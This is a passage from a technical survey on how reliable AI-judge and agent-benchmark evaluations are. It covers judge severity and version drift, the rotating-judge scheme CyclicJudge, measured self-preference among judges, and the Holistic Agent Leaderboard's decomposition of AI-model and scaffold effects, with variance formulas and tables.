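On the Portuguese exam's scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the most severe averaged 189 points below them. All twelve judges correlated about equally well with the human marks, at 0.47 to 0.56, so an evaluator who looked only at correlation would have missed this 219-point spread. Differences in severity accounted for 17% of the variance, a smaller share than in L2-Bench, but trained human examiners are much closer to each other in severity than either group of AI judges. On the English essays, two trained raters differed by about 1% of the score range on average, while the AI judges were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

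All five version changes in the audit shifted severity by more than chance could explain.

| Change of version | Shift in average mark (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The shifts have no common direction, even within the Sonnet family, so an evaluator can't predict the next shift from the last one. Sunkavalli reached all the judges through a single hosting service, and part of each shift could come from changes in the serving software rather than in the AI model.

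A small fixed set of essays is enough to detect most updates. When both versions marked the same 20 essays, a simple paired test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. The 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. The same procedure can also correct the scale. If the evaluator has kept the old version's marks, the new version can mark the same answers, and the average difference in marks gives the change in offset, even if the old version is no longer available.

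During the audit, the provider restricted access to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, after the Portuguese essays but before the English ones, so it has no English results. Losing one judge does limited damage in a design like GIM's, because four other judges have marked the same answers and can still place new AI models. If a bank of items has only one judge and it becomes unavailable, nobody can add an AI model until a replacement has marked the stored answers, if anyone stored them. GIM has some further protection because one of its judges, Gemma 4 31B, has open weights, so an evaluator can keep an unchanged copy.

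### Absolute scores and rankings

Severity caused the most obvious errors where marks had to meet a fixed standard. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Portuguese essays passed on the human marks but failed on Nova Lite's. After Sunkavalli estimated Nova Lite's average severity from 100 human-marked essays and subtracted it, these wrongful fails dropped to 10%. But wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

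Part of the reason may be that severity changes with the quality of the work. On two of the four sets of English essays, every judge was more severe towards better essays. The pattern was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth. Where it holds, subtracting a single severity estimate for each judge leaves weak essays with marks that are too high and strong ones with marks that are too low. This is consistent with GIM's results, which suggest that judges differ in how far apart they place the AI models.

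Sunkavalli also tested whether severity changes the ranking of the judges themselves. Evaluators often choose a judge by its agreement with human marks, and a severe judge might agree poorly only because its marks are uniformly low. The audit measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the judge's marks on the other half, and ranked the judges on that second half with and without the correction.

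Of the 66 pairs of judges, 16 swapped places. The largest swap was 0.029 on the kappa scale, and randomly shuffling the corrections among the judges could produce swaps of up to 0.107, so the result is null. However, the test had little power. It could detect only swaps larger than about 0.11, and all twelve judges had agreement between 0.18 and 0.38. The top five judges on the half used for the ranking were within 0.031 of one another, so the test could not have detected any reordering among the judges an evaluator would be most likely to choose.

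The null result also does not apply to rankings of AI models. Judge severity can still change these rankings when different judges mark different AI models, as it did when GPT 5.4 fell from ninth place to 19th.

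## Rotating judges across items: CyclicJudge

GIM's five judges each marked every answer, which took five times as many judgments as using one judge. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose using a whole panel with no more judgments than a single judge would make. The evaluator shuffles the items and hands them to the judges in turn, so that with five judges, the first marks items 1, 6, 11 and so on. Each answer gets one mark and each judge sees a fifth of the items, so the overlap between judges is deliberately sparse.

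Testing agencies have studied similar schemes for human examiners. Hombo, Donoghue and Thayer (2001), in *A Simulation Study of the Effect of Rater Designs on Ability Estimation*, found that nesting biased the ability estimates of examinees who got the most extreme raters. "Spiral" designs, which rotate the raters, were surprisingly robust.

### Six items, three judges, two AI models

Suppose AI models A and B answer six items, and judges X, Y and Z take the items in turn. On average, A's answers deserve 7 out of 10 and B's deserve 6. X scores one point too high, Y is neutral and Z scores one point too low. Items 1 and 6 are equally difficult, items 2 and 4 are one point easier, and items 3 and 5 are one point harder.

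The items' effects on the score are 0, +1, −1, +1, −1 and 0. The noise-free scores follow, first with the same judge marking both answers to an item, then with B's judges shifted by one place.

| Item | A's judge | A's score | B's score, same judge | Gap | B's judge, shifted | B's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 8 | 7 | 1 | Y | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | Y | 8 | 7 | 1 | Z | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | Z | 5 | 4 | 1 | X | 6 | −1 |
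| 4 | X | 9 | 8 | 1 | Y | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | Y | 6 | 5 | 1 | Z | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | Z | 6 | 5 | 1 | X | 7 | −1 |
| Average | | 7 | 6 | 1 | | 6 | 1 |

When the same judge marks both answers, the data cannot separate the judge's severity from the item's difficulty. Adding any number c to Z's leniency and subtracting c from the effects of items 3 and 6 leaves all twelve scores unchanged. Item 3's low marks could mean that the item is hard or that Z is severe. The same problem occurs in examinations of people. *When less is more*, a study of how to rate students' teamwork, could not distinguish rater error from station error because each exam station had its own raters.

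The gap between A and B is still correct on every item, because the item and judge effects cancel together:

[a(A) + b(i) + g(j)] − [a(B) + b(i) + g(j)] = a(A) − a(B)

So a comparison can be sound even when an effect isn't identified. This one would still be sound without balance, for example if Z marked five of the six items.

With the shifted schedule, the gap on a single item is wrong by one or two points. The average gap is right only because each judge marks two of A's answers and two of B's. If X had marked all six of B's answers, B would have averaged 7 and the average gap would have been zero. An analyst could still recover the true gap by fitting the decomposition, but only from items 1 and 4, where X also marked A's answers.

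Zhu and colleagues rely on balance to derive that the judges' offsets sum to zero within each AI model's average. The sum is exactly zero when the number of marks is a multiple of the number of judges, and otherwise a small remainder is left. Shuffling matters because in an ordered benchmark one judge might get all the coding questions.

An evaluator can give A and B the same judge on each item, without any extra judging, by using one shuffled schedule for every AI model, though the derivation doesn't require this. Then if Z is especially harsh on item 3, both A's and B's scores drop. This could matter a lot, since disagreement between judges about particular items was the largest component in Messing's safety data.

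The common schedule leaves judge severity unidentified, so an evaluator can't place a new AI model using just one of the judges, which GIM's estimated offsets make possible. In *AGC-Bench*, a creativity benchmark, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) used a little more overlap. Two of their three judges marked each answer, with the pair varying between answers. That was enough to estimate severity, at two thirds of the price of a full panel. The most lenient and most severe judges differed by 0.94 standard deviations of answer quality.

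### One judge, every judge or a rotation

For a single AI model, Zhu and colleagues use this decomposition:

score = μ + scenario + generation + judge + residual

A scenario is an item, and a generation is one of several answers that the AI model gives to it. If K judges out of a panel of J mark m answers to each of n items, the variance of the average is

σ²(scenario)/n + σ²(generation)/(nm) + σ²(residual)/(nmK) + [σ²(judge)/K] × (J − K)/(J − 1)

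Adding items or answers does not change the last term. It reaches zero when all J judges take part, because Zhu and colleagues define the right answer as the panel's average.

The table compares three ways to allocate B judge calls per item for a fixed set of items. The last column uses the variances estimated for Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, which are 0.27 for generations, 0.95 for judges and 1.49 for the residual.

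| Scheme | Variance × nB | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Every judge marks each answer | Jσ²(generation) + σ²(residual) | 2.82 |
| A judge drawn at random for each new answer | σ²(generation) + σ²(judge) + σ²(residual) | 2.70 |
| Judges in rotation, one for each new answer | σ²(generation) + σ²(residual) | 1.75 |

We learn little about how the AI model's answers vary by marking one answer five times, and assigning judges at random gives some judges more answers than others. Rotating the judges avoids both problems. Using a single judge for everything does worst, because the full 0.95 remains whatever the budget.

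To test this, Zhu and colleagues had five AI models answer MT-Bench's 80 questions ten times each and complete 50 simulated therapy sessions from the MindEval benchmark five times each. The same five models then judged every response, so the researchers could simulate each scheme by resampling the marks. With five calls per item on MT-Bench, rotating judges gave 27% to 40% less variance than drawing them at random. Rotation also produced the rankings closest to the full panel's.

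| Scheme on MT-Bench, five calls per item | Rank correlation with the panel | How often the wrong AI model came first |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 0.716 | 51% |
| Random judge for each answer | 0.955 | 33% |
| Every judge on each answer | 0.969 | 27% |
| Rotation | 0.980 | 20% |

With 50 calls per item, rotating judges put the wrong AI model first in 0.2% of the samples, while using a single judge still did so in about half of them. Two of the five judges disagree with the panel about which AI model ranks first, and a third has a tie for first place.

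The first-place figures overstate the problem, because the full panel separates Gemini 3 Flash from GPT-5.2 by only 0.03 points on a ten-point scale, and few people would care which came first. On MindEval, all three schemes that used several judges always ranked the full panel's winner first.

The comparison also counts only judge calls. With five calls per item, rotation needs five answers where the full panel needs one, and on MindEval each answer is a ten-turn conversation. An evaluator who pays mainly for generating answers might prefer the full panel. The ranking experiment started at five calls per item, so only the formula supports the cheapest version, which uses one answer and one score per item.

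### Why adding items stops helping

Because Zhu and colleagues fit each AI model separately, their judge variance combines a judge's severity towards all AI models with the judge-by-AI-model interaction. Only the severity cancels when AI models share a judge. The paper's table of average marks, with five judges and five AI models, is enough to separate the two. On MT-Bench, the variance is about 0.34 for severity, 0.33 for the interaction and 0.43 for real differences between the AI models.

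Anand works out what the interaction does to a comparison. Let all the AI models answer the same I items, with the same J judges marking every answer R times. The error variance of an AI model's average, leaving out everything that cancels, is

σ²(mi)/I + σ²(mj)/J + σ²(mij)/(IJ) + σ²(e)/(IJR)

Here m stands for AI model, i for item, j for judge and e for noise between runs. As items are added with a single judge, the error variance shrinks toward σ²(mj), so reliability cannot exceed the ceiling described earlier, σ²(m)/[σ²(m) + σ²(mj)]. With the figures from CyclicJudge, that ceiling is 0.43/(0.43 + 0.33), or 0.57. The estimate is rough because one weak AI model, Qwen, accounts for more than half of the interaction, but it is close to Anand's 0.60 for MT-Bench with nine judges.

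Rotation helps here too. Each judge marks I/J of an AI model's answers, so the interaction is still divided by J, although the evaluator pays for only I marks:

σ²(mi)/I + σ²(mj)/J + [σ²(mij) + σ²(e)]/I

Anand's nine-judge results for MT-Bench imply variances of about 0.044 for σ²(m), 0.286 for σ²(mi), 0.029 for σ²(mj), 0.267 for σ²(mij) and 0.11 for σ²(e). If the judges are random draws from a larger population, putting these variances into the two formulas gives the following reliabilities.

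| Design | Marks per AI model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, 80 items | 80 | 0.54 |
| One judge, unlimited items | unlimited | 0.60 |
| Five judges in rotation, 80 items | 80 | 0.76 |
| Five judges on each of 80 items | 400 | 0.81 |

Eighty marks from a rotating panel are thus worth more than any number from one judge. Anand checked the division by J directly by averaging judges in groups of two or three and treating each average as a single judge. The interaction variance was 0.93 to 1.11 times what the formula predicted. The judges have to be different AI models, because the same weights accessed through a second provider produced at most 5% of the disagreement found between distinct current models.

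Anand ran each judgement three times, which separates σ²(mij) from σ²(e) because a judge that consistently undervalues an answer will do so again, while a chance deviation usually doesn't recur. An evaluator who only wants precision can skip the repeats, since at every budget Anand examined, a single run with more items or judges gave more precise results.

Anand used between 17 and 42 items from each of four sets, and built one of the sets by keeping the items that best separated AI models in a pilot.

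| Item set | Ceiling, six current judges | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 items (six / nine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 0.600 | 5 / 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 0.706 | 3 / 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 0.792 | 1 / 2 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.929 | 0.746 | 1 / 2 |

These ceilings apply to telling configurations apart, where a configuration is an AI model with one of three prompts. The nine-judge ceiling on MT-Bench drops to 0.40 for telling AI models apart. Replacing a general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers raised the benchmark's ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched data, at no extra cost per call. A similar ceiling applies when evaluators run every AI model with one scaffold.

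### Judges who favour particular AI models

If a judge adds f points to each answer it marks from one AI model, and marks a fifth of that AI model's answers, the AI model's average rises by f/5. Rotation therefore reduces the effect of favouritism but doesn't remove it. The full panel's average is raised by the same f/5, so the bias can't be detected by checking whether the rotated scores agree with the panel's.

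Most of the interaction in the CyclicJudge data probably comes from differences in how widely judges spread their scores, not from favouritism. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash gave the five AI models averages from 7.16 to 9.88, while Qwen's ran only from 7.87 to 8.02. Allowing each judge its own spread accounts for about 93% of the interaction on MT-Bench. Qwen ties for first place under its own judgement despite coming last overall, which Zhu and colleagues see as consistent with self-preference. But a judge that gives every model nearly the same mark would produce that result even without self-preference. Anand likewise attributes only 1% to 5% of the interaction to self-preference.

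An effect that accounts for a small share of the variance can still change which of two closely matched models ranks higher. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured favouritism between AI models of the same family, using four open-weight families and 194 prompts. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, and no judge marked its own answers.

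Awuni and colleagues measured how much each judge favored its own family by holding the family being judged fixed and comparing the judges. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from Qwen's judge and 54.4% from the other three, while Yi's got 49.7% from Yi's judge and 42.1% from the other three. Both families therefore gained 7.6 points from their own judge, and the gains across all four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gives a bias of 16 percentage points for Qwen's judge and none for Yi's. That difference mostly reflects quality, because the panel rated Qwen's answers the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

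On a four-judge panel, the average gain of 6.7 points would add about 1.7 points to a family's overall support. For scale, Awuni and colleagues used the median gap between neighbours in the AlpacaEval 2.0 top ten, which is 1.1 points. The gains would cancel if every AI model had one judge from its own family on the panel and those judges were equally biased, but a model with no such judge would be at a disadvantage.

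A rotating panel can reveal some of this favouritism. In the six-item grid, subtracting the gap between A and B on Y's items from the gap on X's items cancels both severity and difficulty. This leaves the difference in how X and Y treat the two AI models, plus noise from the particular items each judge received. With 80 items and five judges, each gap would rest on 16 items, so only strong favouritism would stand out. Favouritism that all the judges share would not show up.

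In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, hiding the names of the AI models removed only about 8% of judges' bias towards their own answers.

An evaluator could instead bar judges from marking models related to them, but then severity would no longer cancel. Suppose X is related to A and Z to B. Y and Z would split A's answers and lower its average by half a point, while X and Y would split B's and raise its average by half a point. Both models would score 6.5, hiding A's real one-point lead. The evaluator would then have to estimate severity, which requires enough answers marked by more than one judge.

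## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: separating AI models from their scaffolds

An AI agent consists of an AI model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop until it finishes a task. A good scaffold can raise an agent's score much as a lenient judge can, so a leaderboard of agents doesn't directly show which models are best. But unlike the judge, the scaffold is part of what customers use, so its effect counts as an error when someone is choosing a model but not when they are choosing a complete agent.

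The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) from Princeton University tests agents on nine benchmarks of programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe a first round of 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000. Before HAL, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of that round's AI models on the same scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues chose the combinations of model and scaffold they thought would give meaningful comparisons, rather than drawing them at random.

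Hardy and colleagues analysed a larger version of the data, with 29,923 pass-or-fail results on 1,117 tasks from 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds. Nine AI models ran on every benchmark, but the average model ran on only 3.4. Eleven scaffolds ran on a single benchmark. The main link between benchmarks is HAL Generalist, a general-purpose scaffold that ran on eight of them. The ninth is a web-browsing test called Online Mind2Web. BrowserUse, which also ran on AssistantBench, is the only scaffold that links it to the others.

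### The pooled decomposition

Hardy's team fitted one decomposition to all nine benchmarks. It expresses the log odds that an agent passes a task as an overall mean plus the ten random effects in this table.

| Effect | Number of levels | Standard deviation (logits) | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 9 | 2.45 | The benchmark is easy for all agents |
| Task | 1,117 | 2.41 | The task is easy for its benchmark |
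| AI model | 54 | 0.78 | The AI model does well on any benchmark with any scaffold |
| Scaffold | 13 | 0.79 | The scaffold helps any AI model on any benchmark |
| AI model × benchmark | 182 | 0.52 | The AI model is unusually good at this benchmark |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 21 | 0.69 | The scaffold suits this benchmark |
| AI model × scaffold | 209 | 0.36 | The two work well together on any benchmark |
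| AI model × scaffold × benchmark | 287 | 0.55 | The two work well together on this benchmark only |
| Task × AI model | 18,856 | 0.88 | The AI model is unusually good at this task |
| Task × scaffold | 2,394 | 1.03 | The scaffold suits this task |

An AI model one standard deviation above average has about 2.2 times the average model's odds of passing any given task. This difference is small compared with those between tasks and between benchmarks. In a standard maximum-likelihood fit, tasks account for 33% of the variance, benchmarks for 26% and AI models for 3%. The Bayesian fit in the table, which adds weak priors on the standard deviations, gives about 30%, 30% and 3%. Ranking AI models can still be possible with a 3% share, because task and benchmark effects cancel when the models take the same tasks.

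### When variance components can be told apart

With this many effects, a path through the incidence graph is no longer enough. Hardy and colleagues instead use a criterion based on which scores share an effect. A variance component links two scores if both contain the same draw of its effect, for example because the same AI model produced both. The covariance between two scores is the sum of the variances of the components that link them. If two components link exactly the same pairs of scores, the data determine only the sum of their variances.

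Suppose many developers each submit one AI model in their own scaffold. Each agent attempts several tasks that no other agent attempts, so task difficulty only adds noise. Let the variance be 0.5 for AI models, 0.3 for scaffolds and 0.2 for their interaction. Two scores from the same agent then have a covariance of 1.0, and two scores from different agents have a covariance of zero. Variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 would give the same covariances, so an analyst could not distinguish the two sets of variances, however much data they had.

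Now suppose every AI model also runs in one shared scaffold, numbered 0. The grid shows which components link the scores of two of these models, A and B. In it, m stands for the AI model, s for the scaffold and ms for their interaction.

| | A in scaffold 1 | A in scaffold 0 | B in scaffold 2 | B in scaffold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in scaffold 1 | m, s, ms | m | none | none |
| A in scaffold 0 | m | m, s, ms | none | s |
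| B in scaffold 2 | none | none | m, s, ms | m |
| B in scaffold 0 | none | s | m | m, s, ms |

Cells containing only m have a covariance of 0.5, cells containing only s have 0.3, and diagonal cells have 1.0, which leaves 0.2 for the interaction. One shared scaffold is therefore enough to separate all three components.

Each component has a grid like this one, with a 1 wherever the component links two scores and a 0 elsewhere. In general, the variances are identified if the grids are linearly independent, meaning that no grid is a sum of multiples of the others. If two sets of variances gave the same covariances, multiplying each grid by the difference between its two variances and adding the results would give zero everywhere. When the grids are independent, this can happen only if every difference is zero, so the two sets must be the same.

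The s-only cells all contain the same single draw, scaffold 0, and one draw is not enough to estimate a variance. The scaffold variance is instead estimated by comparing the variance in scores between AI models under two conditions. It is 1.0 when each model uses its own scaffold and 0.7 when all models share one, so the scaffold variance is the difference, 0.3.

The next table applies the criterion to HAL. The numbers of AI models with more than one scaffold follow from the published counts of AI models and model-scaffold pairs.

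| What the analyst wants to separate | Overlap needed | What HAL has |
|---|---|---|
| General ability from strength on one benchmark | An AI model on several benchmarks | Nine AI models on all nine, others on some |
| A scaffold's general quality from its fit to one benchmark | A scaffold on several benchmarks | HAL Generalist on eight, BrowserUse on two |
| General ability from fit with a scaffold | An AI model with several scaffolds | The nine AI models each used at least nine scaffolds |
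| General model-scaffold fit from fit on one benchmark | The same pair on several benchmarks | Only pairs that include HAL Generalist or BrowserUse |
| Strength on one benchmark from model-scaffold fit there | An AI model with several scaffolds on one benchmark | One AI model on USACO, two on SWE-bench Verified Mini, six or more on each of the others |
| Task difficulty from task interactions | Several AI models and scaffolds on each task | Present throughout, but thin where few AI models changed scaffold |

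Agents rarely ran the same task more than once, so Hardy's team can't separate luck in a run from grading errors or from an agent's particular aptitude for that task, and they combine all three in the residual. They also rule out precise estimates for scaffolds that ran on only one benchmark, and any causal claim about the effect of replacing one scaffold with another.

With only 13 scaffolds, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between them runs from 0.06 to 1.74 logits. At the lower end the choice of scaffold would hardly matter, while at the upper end scaffolds would differ more than twice as much as AI models do.

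### Ranking agents and ranking AI models

For a single benchmark with I tasks and S scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of AI models is

σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(im)/I + σ²(ms)/S + σ²(e)/(IS)]

where i stands for tasks and e for the residual. For ranking complete agents, differences between scaffolds count as real differences, so σ²(s) and σ²(ms) join σ²(m) in the numerator, and only errors that shrink with more tasks remain. The table gives both reliabilities, as medians from the Bayesian fits to each benchmark.

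| Benchmark | Tasks | Agents | AI models | AI models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
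| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

All nine benchmarks rank agents reliably, but most rank AI models poorly. Even unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, because the term σ²(ms)/S doesn't shrink as tasks are added. Using a single judge puts a ceiling on reliability for the same reason.

The published variance shares match these figures only if S is 1, meaning each AI model runs in a single scaffold. Adding scaffolds would therefore help a lot. On GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants, a second scaffold would raise the ceiling from 0.33 to 0.49 and a third to 0.59, while unlimited tasks would add only 0.007.

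Hardy and colleagues also report an "inter-scaffold reliability", the expected correlation between the AI models' results in two scaffolds on the same tasks. It ranges from 0.151 (interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. With many tasks, this reliability is the same ratio as the ceiling, σ²(m)/[σ²(m) + σ²(ms)], so it is not separate evidence.

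Two further fits without priors, one on the scale of points and one on the logit scale, help show how much these ceilings depend on the data and how much on the priors. The appendix gives the variance shares from both fits. The next table gives the ceilings that those shares imply, ordered by how many AI models ran in more than one scaffold.

| Benchmark | AI models with two or more scaffolds | Fit in points | Fit in logits | Bayesian fit in logits |
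|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 1 of 13 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 2 of 24 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 6 of 19 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Online Mind2Web | 10 of 13 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| SciCode | at least 10 of 17 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| TAU-bench Airline | at least 10 of 23 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | at least 11 of 34 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
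| AssistantBench | 12 of 18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| GAIA | 13 of 21 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

On the six benchmarks where ten or more AI models ran in more than one scaffold, the two fits without priors differ by at most 0.12. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, one fit attributes all the relevant variance to the AI models, while the other attributes it all to the interaction between model and scaffold. The criterion implies that such a disagreement is likely, because twelve of the thirteen AI models ran in only one scaffold. For those twelve, the AI-model effect and the interaction link the same pairs of scores, and the thirteenth alone can't separate the two. The Bayesian estimate of 0.38 for USACO falls between the two fits and depends mostly on the prior. Hardy's team warns that USACO has very little variety in its model-scaffold pairs and very wide intervals.

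The high reliability for agents is less sensitive to the method because it depends on the sum of the three components, not on how the total is split among them. On AssistantBench, which has the lowest reliability of the nine, the logit fit without priors gives 0.82 instead of 0.935.

A reliable ranking of agents can still be wrong. Kapoor and colleagues excluded one TAU-bench scaffold from their analysis after an automated log review showed that it had leaked data, which invalidated the results. A scaffold of that name is among the 13 in the later dataset. Unless someone had fixed the leak by then, it accounts for part of what is counted as real differences between agents on TAU-bench. The agents that benefit would keep their lead on new tasks with the same leak, so reliability would be high.

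Hardy's team find that HAL has too little signal for reliable absolute scores on any of the nine benchmarks, even if its rankings are reliable.

### Pooling benchmarks

An AI model's strength on one benchmark may not carry over to others. For someone who wants to know how good it is at agentic work in general, that strength is another error, and only more benchmarks can average it out. With B benchmarks, S scaffolds and N tasks in total, the error variance is

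σ²(bm)/B + σ²(ms)/S + σ²(bms)/(BS) + σ²(im)/N + σ²(e)/(NS)

where b stands for benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Putting the standard deviations from the pooled decomposition into the formula gives similar values.

| Design | Runs per AI model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
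| One benchmark, one scaffold, 100 tasks | 100 | 0.45 |
| One benchmark, one scaffold, unlimited tasks | unlimited | 0.46 |
| Nine benchmarks, one scaffold, 100 tasks in total | 100 | 0.72 |
| Nine benchmarks, one scaffold, unlimited tasks | unlimited | 0.76 |
| Nine benchmarks, two scaffolds, 100 tasks in total | 200 | 0.82 |

The third row depends heavily on σ(ms), the standard deviation of the general fit between AI models and scaffolds. Its estimate is 0.36, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.61, and the reliability falls from 0.85 at the low end of that interval to 0.56 at the high end. The interval is wide partly because, for eleven of the scaffolds, the data can't distinguish a general fit with an AI model from a fit on one benchmark. Almost all the evidence for telling them apart comes from HAL Generalist. The case for more benchmarks is stronger because it is based on AI models that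 ran on several of them.

Pooling can also save money. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, but Hardy's team estimate that running 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of 0.71. When they drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking. That is good enough for a rough ordering, but AI models still moved by four places on average, and the top model changed in 17% of the draws.

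They found the same broad pattern in a second dataset, the Harbor Index, which covers nine AI models and four scaffolds on 82 tasks. But the tasks come from 29 benchmarks, and most benchmarks have too few tasks for an analyst to separate benchmark effects from task effects.

### Agreement with outside benchmarks

If the decomposition separates general ability from the conditions of testing, its estimates should predict results on other benchmarks better than average scores do. Hardy's team compared the AI model rankings from both methods with those from four outside benchmarks, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs. For the two outside benchmarks that overlap with HAL, they first removed the related HAL benchmark.

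| Outside benchmark | AI models | Tau for average scores | Tau for the decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Mean | | 0.46 | 0.79 |

The decomposition did better than the averages on all four benchmarks, but on very few AI models. With six models there are only 15 pairs, of which the decomposition ordered 14 correctly and the averages 10. Bootstrap intervals for the difference include zero on every benchmark, though only barely on two. An analysis that combines all 52 outside results gives 0.63 for the decomposition (interval 0.51 to 0.73) and 0.43 for the averages (interval 0.27 to 0.57).

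The averages are also a weak baseline, because most AI models ran on only some of the benchmarks, and a model that ran mainly on hard ones gets a low average. Any method that adjusts for benchmark difficulty would correct this, including ordinary fixed effects. Comparing the random-effects estimates with fixed-effects estimates from the same data would show whether shrinkage and the scaffold terms add anything.

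### What happens when a link disappears

Hardy and colleagues tested the decomposition by removing parts of the data and refitting the model. The most interesting test removed AssistantBench. Without it, BrowserUse and SeeAct, the two scaffolds used on Online Mind2Web, appear on no other benchmark, so the data cannot separate the benchmark's difficulty from the quality of its scaffolds. They acknowledge that this breaks one of their conditions for identification, but report that the estimates stayed stable.

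This stability is real for the AI models, because the nine that ran everywhere still connect Online Mind2Web to the other benchmarks, and a scaffold's effect cancels when two AI models use the same one. Stability is weak evidence about the scaffolds. Comparing BrowserUse with scaffolds elsewhere now depends on assuming a common distribution, and that assumption made the estimate wrong by 2 units in the example with two groups of AI models. Losing one link among 13 scaffolds would hardly change the variance, whether or not that comparison is right.

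A better test would be to predict a known gap after hiding some of the data. AssistantBench has runs with both BrowserUse and HAL Generalist, so an analyst could delete its BrowserUse runs, predict the gap between the two scaffolds from the remaining data and compare the prediction with the actual gap. One comparison would not prove much, since scaffolds suit some benchmarks better than others, but other benchmarks would allow similar tests for AI models.

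A wider set of removals, which dropped one combination of benchmark and scaffold at a time, did change the components estimated from few links. The scaffold share of the variance ranged from 0.8% to 3.7% and the scaffold-by-benchmark share from zero to 3.5%, while the AI-model share stayed between 2.6% and 4.4%. Removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered the pooled reliability most. That benchmark's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, separates the AI models more than any other scaffold, so the pooled ranking depends heavily on one scaffold on one benchmark.

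### Related AI models

Some of the 54 AI models are the same system at different reasoning settings. Following HAL's practice, Hardy and colleagues count GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two AI models, and the decomposition treats their abilities as independent draws. Performance does differ between settings, and Kapoor and colleagues found that higher effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. But two settings of the same AI model share all their training, so their abilities are surely more alike than those of two AI models picked at random.

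Treating the entries as independent makes the intervals too narrow. Suppose the 54 entries were 27 pairs, with a correlation of 0.8 between the abilities in each pair. For estimating a variance under normal distributions, they would give as much information as 54/(1 + 0.8²), or about 33, independent AI models. The stability checks also treat related entries as separate. When Hardy's team removed one entry at a time, the AI-model share stayed between 2.8% and 3.6%, but removing GPT-5 at one setting leaves its other settings in the data.

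*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same first author, addresses this problem in a study of more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, many of which are modified copies of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues call the problem "pseudo-replication" and warn that it inflates precision and biases results towards the dominant families. They therefore include random effects for the architecture and for the contributor who submitted the entry, and the contributor effect accounts for about 9% of the variance. The equivalent in HAL would be one effect for each base model and another for each reasoning setting within it. The estimate for each setting would then also draw on scores from the same model's other settings, and the analysis could report separately how reliably it ranks base models.

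### Strong AI models in good scaffolds

The decomposition also assumes that an AI model's ability is unrelated to the quality of the scaffolds it runs in. The analysis doesn't test this, and there are reasons to doubt it. Anthropic makes Claude Code, one of the scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, so evaluators would naturally pair it with Anthropic's AI models. Cost may matter too. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive AI model in HAL's first round, was missing from Online Mind2Web, one of the two benchmarks with 300 or more tasks.

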